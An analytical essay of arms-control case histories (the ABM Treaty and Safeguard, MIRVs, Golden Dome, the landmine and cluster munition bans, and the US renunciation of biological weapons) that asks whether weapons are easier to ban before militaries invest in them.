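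The ban probably succeeded more because blinding lasers had little military use than because of its timing. The Pentagon dropped the LCMS easily because few senior officers wanted to blind people, and they might have felt the same after buying 2,500 units. But by then the army would have had trained soldiers, written doctrine and a manufacturer with a much larger contract to defend. Acting in 1995 let the Pentagon avoid a fight over cancelling the program, though nobody can tell whether it would have lost that fight.

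## Case history: the 1972 treaty on missile defences

In the 1970s the United States gave up an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system even though it had already spent billions of dollars on it. ABM systems track incoming nuclear missiles by radar and fire interceptors to destroy them. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit these systems, although one already protected Moscow and the United States had nearly finished a site in North Dakota. In the same negotiations, the two countries did not restrict missiles with multiple warheads, even though the Soviet Union had barely begun to develop them.

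### Why defences could drive an arms race

A nuclear state deters an attack by being able to strike back. If a rival builds interceptors, fewer of the state's warheads will get through, so it has a reason to build more.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country has 200 warheads and its rival builds 100 interceptors. The country can't tell how well the interceptors work, so its planners assume that each will destroy one warhead, and they add 100 warheads. If the interceptors stop only 50, then 250 of the 300 warheads get through, which is 50 more than if the rival had not paid for a defence.

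A weak defence can also make a first strike more tempting. If the rival attacked first and destroyed 150 of the original 200 warheads, it could fire two interceptors at each of the remaining 50. Even if each interceptor had only a 50% chance of success, just 12 or 13 warheads would get through on average. In a crisis, each side might then fear that the other was about to attack.

The two governments accepted both arguments in the preamble to the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), which links limits on defences to a slower race in offensive weapons and a lower risk of nuclear war. American war plans show how a defence could attract more warheads. According to Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017), the US Air Force planned to begin a nuclear war with massive attacks on the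 Soviet ABM system.

### What each side had built

The Soviet Union was ahead at first, with interceptors and large radars around Moscow. The United States planned a system called Sentinel to protect its cities from Soviet and Chinese missiles. In March 1969 President Nixon replaced it with a smaller system, Safeguard, which would mainly protect missile silos and bomber bases. Schwartz (1997), in *Missile Defense*, put Safeguard's expected cost at $10.3 billion, including operating costs.

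The Senate nearly stopped Safeguard that summer. Senator Edmund Muskie wanted to pay for research but warned in the Congressional Record that early deployment could bring "costs and consequences we will regret". On 6 August senators voted on three amendments, which Voteview's *91st Congress > Senate > Vote 53* and its companion pages record:

| Amendment | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Stop all spending on Safeguard, including research | 11 | 89 |
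| Stop Safeguard but allow research on other ABM systems | 50 | 50 |
| Allow research but stop deployment | 49 | 51 |

Because an amendment fails on a tie, the second one had already lost when Vice President Spiro Agnew voted against it, as Time's *Moving Ahead, Nixon Style* pointed out. Schwartz credits Agnew's vote with saving the programme, but it did not change the result. Opponents were one vote short of winning in the Senate, although Time expected Safeguard to pass much more easily in the House. Researchers have since used votes on missile defence to test whether defence contracts sway senators.

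A year later the Senate voted 52 to 47 to keep $322.2 million for additional sites. Congress then became more cautious and limited construction to two sites, one near Grand Forks Air Force Base in North Dakota and the other near Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana.

By February 1972, according to the Department of Defense's *FY 73 Safeguard Program* (1972), builders had completed about 80% of the Grand Forks site and 5–10% of the Malmstrom site. The Pentagon had ordered all the ground equipment for both, and factories were making the interceptors. Safeguard had received about $2.5 billion over the previous two budget years. The Pentagon wanted another $1.5 billion for the next year and still hoped to build 12 sites.

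The United States had spent heavily on the system and its production, but its forces did not yet depend on it. The first site would not be ready until October 1974.

### What the treaty limited

Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the treaty in Moscow on 26 May 1972. It set a ceiling on the kind of defence that both countries were already building and banned several kinds that neither had in service.

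| Subject | Rule in 1972 | State of the technology |
|---|---|---|
| Defence of the whole country | Prohibited | The United States had a plan for 12 sites |
| Fixed sites on land | One around the capital and one around missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors each | In service around Moscow and under construction in the United States |
| Systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers | No development, testing or deployment | None in service |
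| Launchers that fire several interceptors at once or reload rapidly | No development, testing or deployment | None in service |
| Testing of fixed, land-based systems | Allowed at agreed ranges, with up to 15 launchers per country | Active programmes in both countries |

The treaty also let both countries modernise their permitted systems. It had no end date, but either country could withdraw on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests.

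Because Grand Forks and Malmstrom both protected missile silos, the United States could keep only one of them, and it cancelled Malmstrom. In the *Protocol to the Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1974), the two governments agreed to cut the limit to one site each, and the change took effect in May 1976. The Soviet Union kept Moscow and the United States kept Grand Forks.

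### Why a limit was possible despite the investment

The United States and the Soviet Union joined the treaty even though both had already invested in missile defences. This counts against a strong version of the claim that weapons are easier to prohibit before militaries and industries invest in them. However, the treaty limited missile defences but let each side keep a site, so both gave up less than they would have under a ban.

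American investment may even have helped bring about the treaty. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron 2020) describes how Nixon wanted money for Safeguard so that he could trade limits on it for a halt to the Soviet build-up of offensive missiles. The Soviet government, worried about American ABM technology, pressed for a treaty on defences alone. In May 1971 the two sides agreed to combine a treaty on defences with some limits on offensive weapons.

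The Pentagon made the same argument in its 1972 budget review, saying that its ABM programmes gave Moscow an incentive to negotiate. Officials asking for money have good reason to call a weapon a bargaining chip, but the Soviet negotiating position suggests that the ABM programmes had some value as one.

Safeguard was also easier to trade away because many people doubted it would work. The Pentagon reported that 19 of its first 23 system tests had succeeded, two had partly succeeded and two had failed. But the intercepts it described were of single test warheads, which are far easier to stop than a large attack. Even the Pentagon thought the Soviet threat in the late 1970s might be too great for the four sites it then wanted to build.

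Cost and domestic politics also favoured limiting ABM systems. Cameron argues that the backlash against the Vietnam War was growing into a revolt against containing communism by military means, and that Nixon's ABM programme was one of its early targets. Critics said the programme was expensive and technically infeasible. The vote of August 1969 was a sign to Nixon that he would struggle to get money for new nuclear programmes if the talks failed. By agreeing to limits, he gave up ABM sites that Congress might never have paid for, and in return the Soviet Union gave up the chance to build more of its own.

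It also helped that the treaty needed only two parties. Scharre and Lamberth argue that arms control becomes more feasible when fewer states have to cooperate. In 1972 no third country could have undermined the deal by building a large missile defence of its own.

Each side could check on the other by satellite, without the inspections that had caused trouble in other talks. The treaty prohibited interfering with these satellites or deliberately concealing anything from them. An ABM site needed large radars that took years to build. The Pentagon estimated that a defence of Washington would not be ready until early 1979, even if preparations began in 1972. A country that broke the limit by building a new site would probably have given its rival years of warning.

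People who depended on the programme still lost out. An army engineer had told residents of Conrad, Montana, that their town would double in size within a few years. Malmstrom Air Force Base's *SAFEGUARD ABM Program in North Central Montana* (2025) describes how the cancellation instead left thousands of workers in the region without jobs. The army estimated the "lost effort" across the whole Safeguard programme at $481 million. The federal government spent millions of dollars to stabilise the local economy, much as the Tokugawa government had paid its gunsmiths.

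Despite these losses, the Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to 2. According to the U.S. Army's *Senate ratifies ABM Treaty*, the two opponents thought it immoral to give up an available way to protect Americans from nuclear attack.

Congress then abandoned Grand Forks, the site the treaty allowed the United States to keep. The site became fully operational on 1 October 1975, after the country had spent nearly $6 billion on Safeguard, and in January 1976 Congress ordered its immediate closure. The House Appropriations Committee had concluded that new Soviet missiles with multiple warheads would make a single site almost useless. *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard* describes a system once central to American defence policy that became "apparently dispensable almost overnight".

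The United States had no legal obligation to scrap its finished weapon, but did so because the weapon was no longer worth its running costs. This supports the rival explanation. The Soviet Union kept its defence of Moscow, so either the two governments valued their systems differently or one could close its system more easily than the other.

### The multiple warheads left out

A missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) carries several warheads that it can send to separate targets. MIRVs offered a cheap way to overwhelm a defence, because one new missile could force the defender to use several interceptors.

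Missiles with multiple warheads also made a first strike more attractive. Suppose two countries each have 100 missiles in silos, and it takes two warheads to destroy a silo. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker that fires all its missiles can destroy only 50 of the other side's. If each carries three, the attacker can destroy all 100 with 67 missiles and keep 33 in reserve.

Alongside the ABM Treaty, Nixon and Brezhnev signed a five-year agreement that froze the number of missile launchers. It allowed the Soviet Union 1,618 launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles and the United States 1,056, but did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry. The Nixon administration told critics that the United States would still lead in warheads, with around 3,200 on MIRVed missiles when the agreement expired in 1977.

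In a 1985 article that Cameron discusses, the strategist Thomas Schelling complained that arms control had gone wrong after 1972. He said this was because negotiators argued over numbers of weapons and neglected destabilising technology, including the number of warheads available for each target.

The timing strongly supports the argument that the two countries missed an opportunity to ban MIRVs, multiple warheads on one missile that can be aimed at separate targets. In February 1972 the Pentagon was still unsure whether the Soviet Union could aim warheads independently. One Soviet missile carried three warheads, but American analysts had seen no test of it since November 1970. The United States had already begun to fit MIRVs to its own missiles, so a ban would have been early only for the Soviet Union. Because the treaty allowed each side so few interceptors, both also had less need for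 extra warheads to get past them.

The American lead in MIRVs was soon less useful than it had seemed. Soviet MIRVs were in service by the time Congress closed Safeguard, and they helped make the system obsolete. As in Canfil's model, the leader kept a weapon that its rival later matched, although MIRVs were not secret.

In reply to Schelling, Cameron argues that American leaders wanted more from arms control than a stable balance between the two arsenals. They also wanted to persuade allies such as West Germany that the United States would still defend them, so that those allies would not build their own nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had caught up in missile launchers, but better technology let American officials claim that the United States was still ahead.

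New weapons also helped Nixon win support for the agreements from conservatives and the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird insisted on improvements to American forces, so a demand for a MIRV ban could have reduced support for the ABM Treaty.

This reply is better at explaining why American leaders wanted to keep MIRVs than at showing that they were right to. Cameron accepts that the military significance of the technological lead was highly contestable, and that officials may have valued it more as a symbol. American leaders might have found another way to reassure allies, but it is hard to know whether the Pentagon and the Senate would have accepted a treaty that limited both defences and MIRVs.

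Another objection is that a ban would have been hard to verify. A satellite can photograph a silo but can't count the warheads inside the missile. A ban on test flights might have been easier to check, because American analysts had noticed that the Soviet missile could vary how it released its three warheads. But they disagreed about what this meant, so even a test ban could have led to disputes.

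In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences but not MIRVs, partly because American leaders doubted that Safeguard was worth its cost, while MIRVs worked and gave them a lead. A ban on MIRVs would have come before the Soviet Union had invested much in them, but the United States expected to benefit from going ahead.

### Research until the 2002 withdrawal

Both governments had held that a treaty should not limit research and development. The Pentagon argued that continued research would provide a defence for missile silos if the Soviet Union broke the treaty, help American engineers design missiles that could get past Soviet interceptors, and keep open the option of defending the whole country. It planned to organise the work so that it could deploy a system quickly if the treaty collapsed.

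In 1983 President Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on missile defences that included weapons in space. Between then and early 1997, the United States spent $51 billion on missile defence, in 1996 dollars. The original plan for a shield in space failed because of its cost, technical problems and weak political support, according to *De ce scutul antirachetă „Golden Dome” al lui Trump riscă să aibă*, a summary of Bloomberg reporting in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul.

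The treaty still influenced American behaviour in its last months. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, November 2001) reported that the George W. Bush administration wanted to remove the treaty's limits but had postponed some tests while it sought support from Russia and others after the September 11 attacks. The United States gave six months' notice on 13 December 2001 and left the treaty on 13 June 2002. A few days later, it began work on a missile defence site in Alaska that the treaty would have banned, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*.

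Leaving the treaty did not lead to a shield against a major attack. War on the Rocks' *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* estimates that the United States has spent more than $500 billion (in 2025 dollars) on missile defence over about seven decades. The article argues that no American system has proved able to stop even one long-range missile or warhead under the conditions of a real nuclear attack. It opposes Golden Dome, the latest American plan for a national shield, but its argument is consistent with the small size of the system that followed the withdrawal.

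### Golden Dome and the limits of a deployment rule

President Trump ordered the Golden Dome missile defence system in January 2025. It would include interceptors in orbit, which the 1972 treaty banned countries from even testing. Trump first put the cost at $175 billion. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, now estimates about $185 billion through 2035, according to El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028*. The first stage, due by 2028, would mostly connect and improve existing systems, and the second, planned for 2035, would add newer technology.

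The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates a much higher cost, $1.2 trillion over 20 years, for a system that broadly matches Trump's order. The office based the estimate on its own example because the administration has not published a full design. The example has 7,800 interceptors in space, but TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome* reports that they could engage only 10 targets at once. Even the whole system could not fully counter a large Russian or Chinese attack.

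By April 2026 Congress had provided about $22.9 billion, roughly an eighth of Guetlein's estimate. That month the Space Force announced contracts worth up to $3.2 billion for 12 companies to develop space-based interceptors. Bloomberg reported in late November that the Pentagon had dropped several companies from parts of the competition after poor results at the first milestone (CNA, *SpaceX, others cut from Golden Dome software contracts, Bloomberg News reports*). SpaceX was cut from the software competition but remained in the hardware competition.

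Future funding is uncertain. Senate appropriators cut a $17.5 billion request for 2027 to $9.4 billion, according to the Cato Institute's *Senate Decreases Golden Dome Funds in Recent Appropriations*. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January 2027, have questioned the programme's cost and whether the country needs it. Guetlein has said he won't go ahead with the space-based interceptors if they prove unaffordable.

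The Cato Institute, which opposes Golden Dome, argues that it is far easier to stop a wasteful weapon before anyone builds it than years later. Congress did stop Safeguard, but only after the country had spent nearly $6 billion on it.

The ABM Treaty lasted almost 30 years while research continued, so a limit on deployment can survive for a long time without a ban on research. Allowing research probably helped the treaty win acceptance, since neither government wanted to limit research and satellites could not see inside laboratories. But it also kept engineers and companies working on missile defence, and made it easier for a later government to start building defences once it had decided to leave the treaty.

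The treaty may also have lasted partly because research produced little that worked. The ban on space-based interceptors ended in 2002, yet no country has deployed any since. If cost and technical difficulty were enough to prevent deployment for more than two decades without a treaty, they probably did much to prevent it before 2002 as well. A limit on deployment would be harder to maintain if research produced a cheap and reliable defence, because either government could then withdraw with six months' notice and a design ready to build.

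## Case histories: landmines and cluster munitions

Unlike blinding lasers, which states banned before any army relied on them, anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions had been in dozens of armies' arsenals for years when large groups of governments banned them, in 1997 and 2008 respectively. Armies had invested mostly in stocks, training and doctrine, because mines in particular cost little to make.

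### How common the weapons were

An anti-personnel mine explodes when a person steps on or near it. Jennifer Erickson's *Changing History* describes it as a low-cost way to protect territory from invasion. Armies had used such mines since the American Civil War. In the first *Landmine Monitor* report (1999), Human Rights Watch and its partners cited American estimates that factories made at least 190 million of them between 1968 and 1993. The report counted 54 countries that had produced the mines and 34 that had exported them. In the fifteen years to 1993, soldiers and rebels laid more than 65 million.

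The same report put the world's stockpile at more than 250 million mines in 108 countries. The World Economic Forum's *Two decades later and illegal landmines are still stockpiled* (2019) puts it at 160 million before the ban took effect. By either estimate, armies had a large stockpile to give up.

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters many small explosives over a wide area. Some fail to explode and can kill people years later. Armies first used these weapons in the Second World War, but in the 1970s only the United States, Britain, France and Germany had the technology. Erickson reports that by the time campaigners took up the subject after the Cold War, at least 34 countries had produced cluster munitions and at least 77 had stockpiled them.

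Nobody has a reliable count of the people these weapons hurt before the bans. Campaigners began systematically recording mine casualties in 1999. By 2025 they had counted 165,724 people killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives, according to Common Dreams.

### The failed attempt of the 1970s

Governments discussed restricting landmines and cluster munitions in the 1970s. Experts at a 1973 Red Cross meeting warned that some uses of mines harmed civilians and soldiers alike, and they criticized cluster munitions more strongly. The following year, Sweden and six other states proposed a ban on cluster munitions. By 1976 the ban had only 13 supporters, so these states dropped the idea and backed proposals that seemed more likely to pass.

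The talks on mines stalled over whether self-destruct mechanisms would solve the problem. The major powers blamed guerrillas and poorly run armies for the harm. The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons limited where armies could lay mines but did not cover cluster munitions.

The history of cluster munitions seems to count against the claim that weapons are easier to ban before militries and industries invest in them. An attempt to ban them failed when four countries could make them, and another succeeded after at least 34 had made them. But the four included the United States, the strongest military power in the West, which had recently used them in Vietnam. Even a few countries that have a weapon can block a ban if they are powerful and value the weapon.

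### How the campaigns won

Better evidence about mines emerged in the 1980s, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and as Western aid organisations reached areas affected by the Vietnam War. The ICRC and human rights groups published figures from field hospitals that showed the problem was much larger than people had known. Photographs of survivors who had lost limbs made the figures easier to grasp.

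In 1992 six humanitarian organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. They worked in mined countries and had no background in disarmament. They told survivors' stories, enlisted celebrities and argued that mines broke the existing rule that armies must distinguish civilians from combatants. They also tried to lower governments' estimates of mines' military utility by recruiting retired military leaders, who said that the weapons were unreliable and had little strategic value.

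When the CCW review conference failed to agree on a total ban in 1996, Canada invited sympathetic states to negotiate outside the UN. Only states that supported a ban had full voting rights, and they could settle disagreements by a two-thirds majority, so no single government had the veto it had in the CCW. The United States asked for exceptions, and the organisers refused.

In December 1997, 122 countries signed the Mine Ban Treaty. It prohibits using, making, stockpiling and transferring anti-personnel mines. Each member has four years to destroy its stocks and ten years to clear its minefields.

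Erickson adds that some mine producers supported the treaty because they expected to earn more from clearing mines than from selling them. Fewer companies may defend a cheap weapon than an expensive one, even if armies use the cheap one widely.

The landmine campaigners had left cluster munitions out of their campaign because they feared losing governments' support. Criticism of the use of cluster munitions in Kosovo and Chechnya revived the subject around 1999, and Israel's use of them in Lebanon in 2006 made it more urgent. Norway then led negotiations outside the UN, and states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in May 2008.

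Supporters of the cluster munitions treaty had to compromise more than the landmine campaigners had. They defined cluster munitions narrowly enough for states to keep developing some versions with more accurate targeting and electronic self-destruct mechanisms. Erickson thinks this helped some sceptical states accept the treaty. The narrow definition also left states with advanced technology a substitute, so they gave up less than states that could not afford one.

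### The holders that stayed out

Participation in the Mine Ban Treaty was high among major landmine producers. By March 1999, eight of the twelve biggest producers and exporters of the previous thirty years, including Belgium, France, Italy and Britain, had signed it and stopped production.

Four countries that did not sign the Mine Ban Treaty held roughly three-quarters of the world's estimated stockpile of mines. China had an estimated 110 million, Russia 60–70 million, the United States 11 million and India 4–5 million.

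The main American objection to the landmine treaty concerned Korea, where the United States counted on mines to help stop an invasion from the North. In 1998 it said it would sign the treaty in 2006 if it had found alternatives by then, but it never joined. Outside Korea, it promised to give up mines that don't disable themselves, and it destroyed 3.3 million older mines as part of that promise. It was willing to give up mines it could replace, but not those in its plan for defending Korea, for which it thought there was no good substitute.

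Russia and China endorsed a ban as a future goal, and Russia said in the late 1990s that it was willing to join "in the foreseeable future". Such statements require almost nothing of a government, and neither country has joined.

The United States and Russia also stayed out of the cluster munitions treaty. Both had used the weapons in war and considered them useful, and the United States argued that better technology could reduce the harm to civilians.

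Even so, some states outside the Mine Ban Treaty changed their behaviour. By 1999 every past exporter except Iraq had at least said it no longer exported mines, and researchers found no significant shipments in 1998 or early 1999. This supports Renic's suggestion that a ban can stigmatise a weapon among states that refuse to sign. The treaty may explain only part of the change, because the United States had already suspended its exports in 1992.

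### What the treaties changed

This table shows each treaty's progress. Most of the recent figures are from Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) and *Cluster munitions ban treaty under pressure* (2026), which describe the latest *Landmine Monitor* and *Cluster Munition Monitor*. The figures for destroyed cluster munitions are official ones from the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026).

| | Anti-personnel mines | Cluster munitions |
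|---|---|---|
| Countries that had produced them before the ban | 54 | At least 34 |
| Treaty members in 2026 | 162 | 112 |
| Stocks destroyed by members | More than 55 million mines | 1.5 million munitions, containing 178.5 million small explosives |
| Non-members that make them or have not ruled it out | 15 | 18 |
| Confirmed recent use by members | Ukraine | None |
| Recent use by non-members | Iran, Myanmar, North Korea, Russia | Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand, Ukraine |
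| Recorded casualties in 2025 | 6,929, including other leftover explosives | 1,063 |

Members of both treaties have mostly kept their promise to destroy their stocks. Of the 162 members of the Mine Ban Treaty, 157 report having no stockpile, and all 41 members of the Convention on Cluster Munitions that declared stocks have destroyed them. The World Economic Forum put the world's remaining stockpile of mines at about 50 million in 2019, some 110 million fewer than before the Mine Ban Treaty. Members destroyed only about half that number, so either non-members also destroyed many mines or the early estimates were too high.

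Landmine production fell sharply and then recovered slightly. As few as three countries may have made mines in 2008, according to Global Issues, but five now appear to be producing or developing them: India, Myanmar, Poland, Russia and South Korea. Cluster munition production has also resumed in places. Israel said in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped, but it has since agreed a three-year contract with the United States, according to The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026).

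Casualty figures are a poor guide to whether members obey the treaties. The mine figure for 2025 was the highest since 2020, but it includes people injured by explosives from old wars and people in countries outside the treaty, such as Syria and Myanmar. The Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that casualties in Syria rose by more than half, to 1,602, as civilians returned home after the Assad government fell. Myanmar had the most casualties, 1,891, and both its army and its rebels still use mines widely.

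Mines Action Canada (2026) attributes 946 of the 1,063 cluster munition casualties to new attacks and 117 to unexploded remnants. At least 927 of the casualties were in Ukraine. Members of the cluster munitions treaty have kept to it, but it has not protected people in the war between Russia and Ukraine, neither of which has joined.

### Visible victims

The landmine and cluster munition bans only partly support the claim that weapons are easier to prohibit before militaries and industries invest in them. The countries with the most mines did not join the mine ban, as one would expect if entrenched weapons are hard to give up. But other governments agreed to ban both weapons even though many armies already used them, partly because campaigners could show what the weapons had done to civilians. Campaigns that begin before a weapon is used don't have that evidence.

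Evidence of harm was not enough to secure a ban. Erickson points out that people already knew about the effects of cluster munitions in the 1970s, but the proposed ban still failed. She argues that the superpowers' interests dominated arms control during the Cold War, and that the uncertainty after it ended gave smaller states and campaigners more room to act. Moving negotiations out of the CCW, which operated by consensus, also mattered. The same campaigners, with the same evidence, had failed to get a mine ban there a year before the treaty.

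That choice of forum also helps explain why major powers did not join. A campaign that negotiates without a weapon's main holders can get a strong text quickly, but it gives up the chance to bargain with them. Late bans may therefore lack the major powers partly because of how states negotiated them. A weaker landmine treaty with an exception for Korea might have attracted the United States, but it would have invited other governments to ask for their own exceptions.

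In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, Rosert and Sauer warn that an argument from these two bans may not work against autonomous weapons. Campaigners called mines and cluster munitions indiscriminate, meaning they cannot distinguish civilians from combatants, and many say the same about autonomous weapons. But if that is the objection, an autonomous weapon becomes acceptable once it can tell the two apart. Rosert and Sauer would rather argue that letting a machine decide to kill someone violates human dignity, however accurate the machine is.

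Rosert and Sauer see practical obstacles to copying the landmine campaign for autonomous weapons. Mines cause a recognisable injury, but autonomous weapons have no characteristic wound because engineers can add autonomy to almost any weapon. A weapon that chooses its own targets may look the same as one that a person controls remotely. Without victims or a clear image of the weapon, campaigners have relied on the phrase "killer robots", which attracts attention but makes the problem sound like science fiction. Rosert and Sauer recommend a legal duty to keep weapons under human control, which would not require negotiators to define a whole category of devices.

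The ban on blinding lasers shows that a weapon can be banned without many victims. People could easily imagine being blinded, and the weapon had little military value. Victims may matter more when armies value the weapon, because campaigners have to overcome stronger objections. If so, early campaigns against weapons that armies expect to be useful would most need to follow the landmine model, but they would have few victims to point to.

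### The withdrawals since 2025

Lithuania became the first country to leave the cluster munitions treaty on 6 March 2025, according to the Cluster Munition Coalition's *Major Findings Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025). That December, Lithuania, Estonia and Latvia became the first countries to leave the Mine Ban Treaty, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. All five blamed Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, as the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* reports.

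Poland and Finland are already planning to rearm. Poland plans to buy almost 15 million mines from domestic manufacturers, and Finland plans to begin producing one million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Together, these mines would equal more than a quarter of all those that treaty members have destroyed. Poland alone would have more mines than the United States had in 1999.

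Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it would "suspend" the Mine Ban Treaty during its war with Russia, which has used mines extensively there. The Star's *Landmine casualties hit a four-year high* (2025) cites military analysts who thought the step could help slow Russian advances. The treaty does not allow suspension, so it still binds Ukraine. Ukraine has nevertheless made and used new mines, including drone-dropped and 3D-printed ones.

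Restraint outside the treaty has weakened too. The Trump administration reversed earlier American limits on mines in 2025. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026) cites evidence from the latest *Landmine Monitor* that American forces may have scattered anti-vehicle mines from the air in Iran in March 2026. This would not have breached the treaty, which covers only anti-personnel mines and which the United States has not joined, but it would suggest that the stigma against mines has faded in Washington.

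The Marshall Islands and Tonga joined the Mine Ban Treaty in 2025, bringing its membership to 166, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025 Major Findings* (2025). Lebanon has since joined in the middle of a conflict, so membership has fallen by only four from that total despite five withdrawals. But the five countries that left worry about a Russian invasion, so their departure is better evidence than the total of whether the ban can survive a serious threat.

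### Had members stopped needing the weapons?

The rival explanation is that members gave up weapons they no longer needed. Mines are mainly useful for slowing an invading army, and most European governments signed the Mine Ban Treaty in the 1990s, when the Soviet Union had collapsed and few of them expected an invasion. Once the threat returned, several of the states closest to Russia wanted mines again.

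Early signs showed which governments valued mines most. In 1999 Finland was the only European Union member that had not signed the treaty. Human Rights Watch and its partners also doubted that Greece, Lithuania and Poland intended to ratify it soon, and Poland still had not done so ten years later. Ukraine had signed but held the world's fifth-largest stockpile. Finland, Lithuania and Poland have now left the treaty, and Greece and Ukraine still hold stockpiles in breach of it.

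The Mine Ban Treaty did more than confirm decisions that governments had already made. Of the 36 former producers that had signed by 1999, 17 had not restricted production beforehand, even in a policy statement. Several of these 17 had been large exporters, so they also gave up foreign sales. They might have stopped making mines without the treaty, however, since armies were buying fewer of them.

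Military need also depends on what a rival does. Russia never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, so neighbours that gave up their mines got no Russian restraint in return. In the earlier worked examples, a state accepted a ban because its rivals would obey it too. Finland and Poland never had that benefit, and they could do without it only while a Russian attack seemed unlikely. A late ban that fails to attract the main holders is therefore weakest among the states that border them.

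Destroying stocks did not make rearmament very difficult either. In 1999 researchers found little evidence that countries were dismantling or converting their mine factories, as the treaty called for. Mines are also simple enough for Ukraine to produce during a war. Members had reversed much of their investment in mines, but a state that feels threatened can rebuild it within a few years.

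## Case histories: giving up biological and chemical arsenals

Although the countries with the most landmines never joined the landmine ban, the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) both promised to give up biological and chemical arsenals they had spent decades building. These are the strongest cases against a simple reading of the timing claim, that governments will not give up weapons they have invested in heavily.

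President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969. In *A Farewell to Germs*, Tucker (2002) studied how the Nixon administration reached the decision and what unintended consequences followed. Many of the officials' internal papers from the time are now public.

### What the United States had built

Biological weapons spread living organisms, such as bacteria or viruses, to infect people, animals or crops. The United States had worked on them since the Second World War. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird expected growing criticism of this work and asked for a review in April 1969, according to Wampler's *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (2001). Officials from several departments reported their findings that November in the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare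 and Agents* (1969).

The biological programme cost an estimated $36.4 million a year, including $29.4 million for research and testing, $5.5 million for a pilot factory and $1.5 million for new stocks. The Pentagon's 1972 request for the Safeguard missile defence system was about forty times the programme's annual cost.

The American biological warfare programme had produced few usable weapons. The armed forces had eight aircraft spray devices and no missiles that could deliver germs, although engineers had designed a warhead for one. A 1970 inventory lists 220 pounds (100 kilograms) of anthrax. The forces had plans and field manuals for biological warfare, but they could not have relied on it for much with only eight sprayers.

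### Why officials doubted the weapons

In October 1969 the staff of the National Security Council, which advises the president, concluded that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility". Nobody could reliably predict their effects or confine them to a target. Retaliating with them would be especially awkward, because the United States would have to recognise an outbreak as an attack, strike back, and then wait for the enemy to fall ill. In an all-out war, nuclear weapons would probably have made biological weapons redundant.

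Keeping the option open would also have cost more than the existing budget, because the staff thought the programme would have to grow to provide a full capability. Biological agents decay, so the army had to keep replacing them. It spent $800,000 a year on 16 tons of wheat rust, a fungus that destroys crops. In the earlier worked example, a state found it easier to give up a weapon that needed an expensive refit. Biological weapons similarly needed some spending every year to replace decayed agents, and a larger investment to become useful.

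Laird's office recommended limiting the programme to defensive research, and every agency agreed except the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services. The review listed some arguments for keeping the weapons: they might deter a biological attack, they cost little, and restarting production from nothing would take two or three years.

The chiefs also wanted to keep the option of making toxins, which are poisons that living things produce. But they thought only one toxin in the American stockpile deserved further research. Nixon also renounced toxin weapons in February 1970. The chiefs seem to have objected more because they generally disliked losing options than because they planned to use the weapons.

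Scientists outside the Pentagon pressed for the same result. The biologist Matthew Meselson, a former Harvard colleague of national security adviser Henry Kissinger, sent Kissinger studies arguing that biological weapons were risky and of little use. Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, passed on a similar recommendation from a panel of scientists.

The decision was also politically attractive to Nixon. The public was angry about the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam and about a series of accidents with chemical weapons. Congress had just agreed to cut research on biological and chemical weapons by about 11%. The day after his announcement, Nixon had Kissinger tell White House staff that his predecessor, Lyndon Johnson, could not have achieved as much.

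### Keeping cheap weapons out of other hands

Nixon may also have wanted to discourage poorer countries from building biological weapons. Officials noted that even a state with little modern industry could make crude ones cheaply. With such weapons, a poor country could threaten a nuclear power that it could not match in any other way.

*Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, suggests that Nixon may have wanted to mislead other governments when he implied that biological weapons were not worth having. Secret American field trials had shown that germs could kill on a huge scale.

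Officials may have called the weapons useless in public to discourage other countries from acquiring them, so historians should be careful about using those statements as proof. But officials expressed the same doubts in secret, where they had no foreign audience to mislead. The National Security Council staff's summary cites the weapons' doubtful military value and political drawbacks, and does not mention discouraging other countries.

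The two accounts are compatible, because a second way to kill a city's population adds little for a country with thousands of nuclear warheads but might add a great deal for a country with none. The United States could therefore give up a weapon that was nearly worthless to it and hope that others, in whose hands it was dangerous, would forgo it too. Britain had supported the balloon ban in 1907 for similar reasons.

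### Why tear gas was harder to give up

The 1969 review also covered chemical weapons and tear gas, so it shows how one government treated three kinds of weapon at the same time. The U.S. State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* reports that Laird had told his staff to stop using the term "chemical and biological warfare" because it lumped together two separate programmes. Nixon dropped the term in the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969). Separating the two programmes let him abandon biological weapons without reopening the case for chemical ones.

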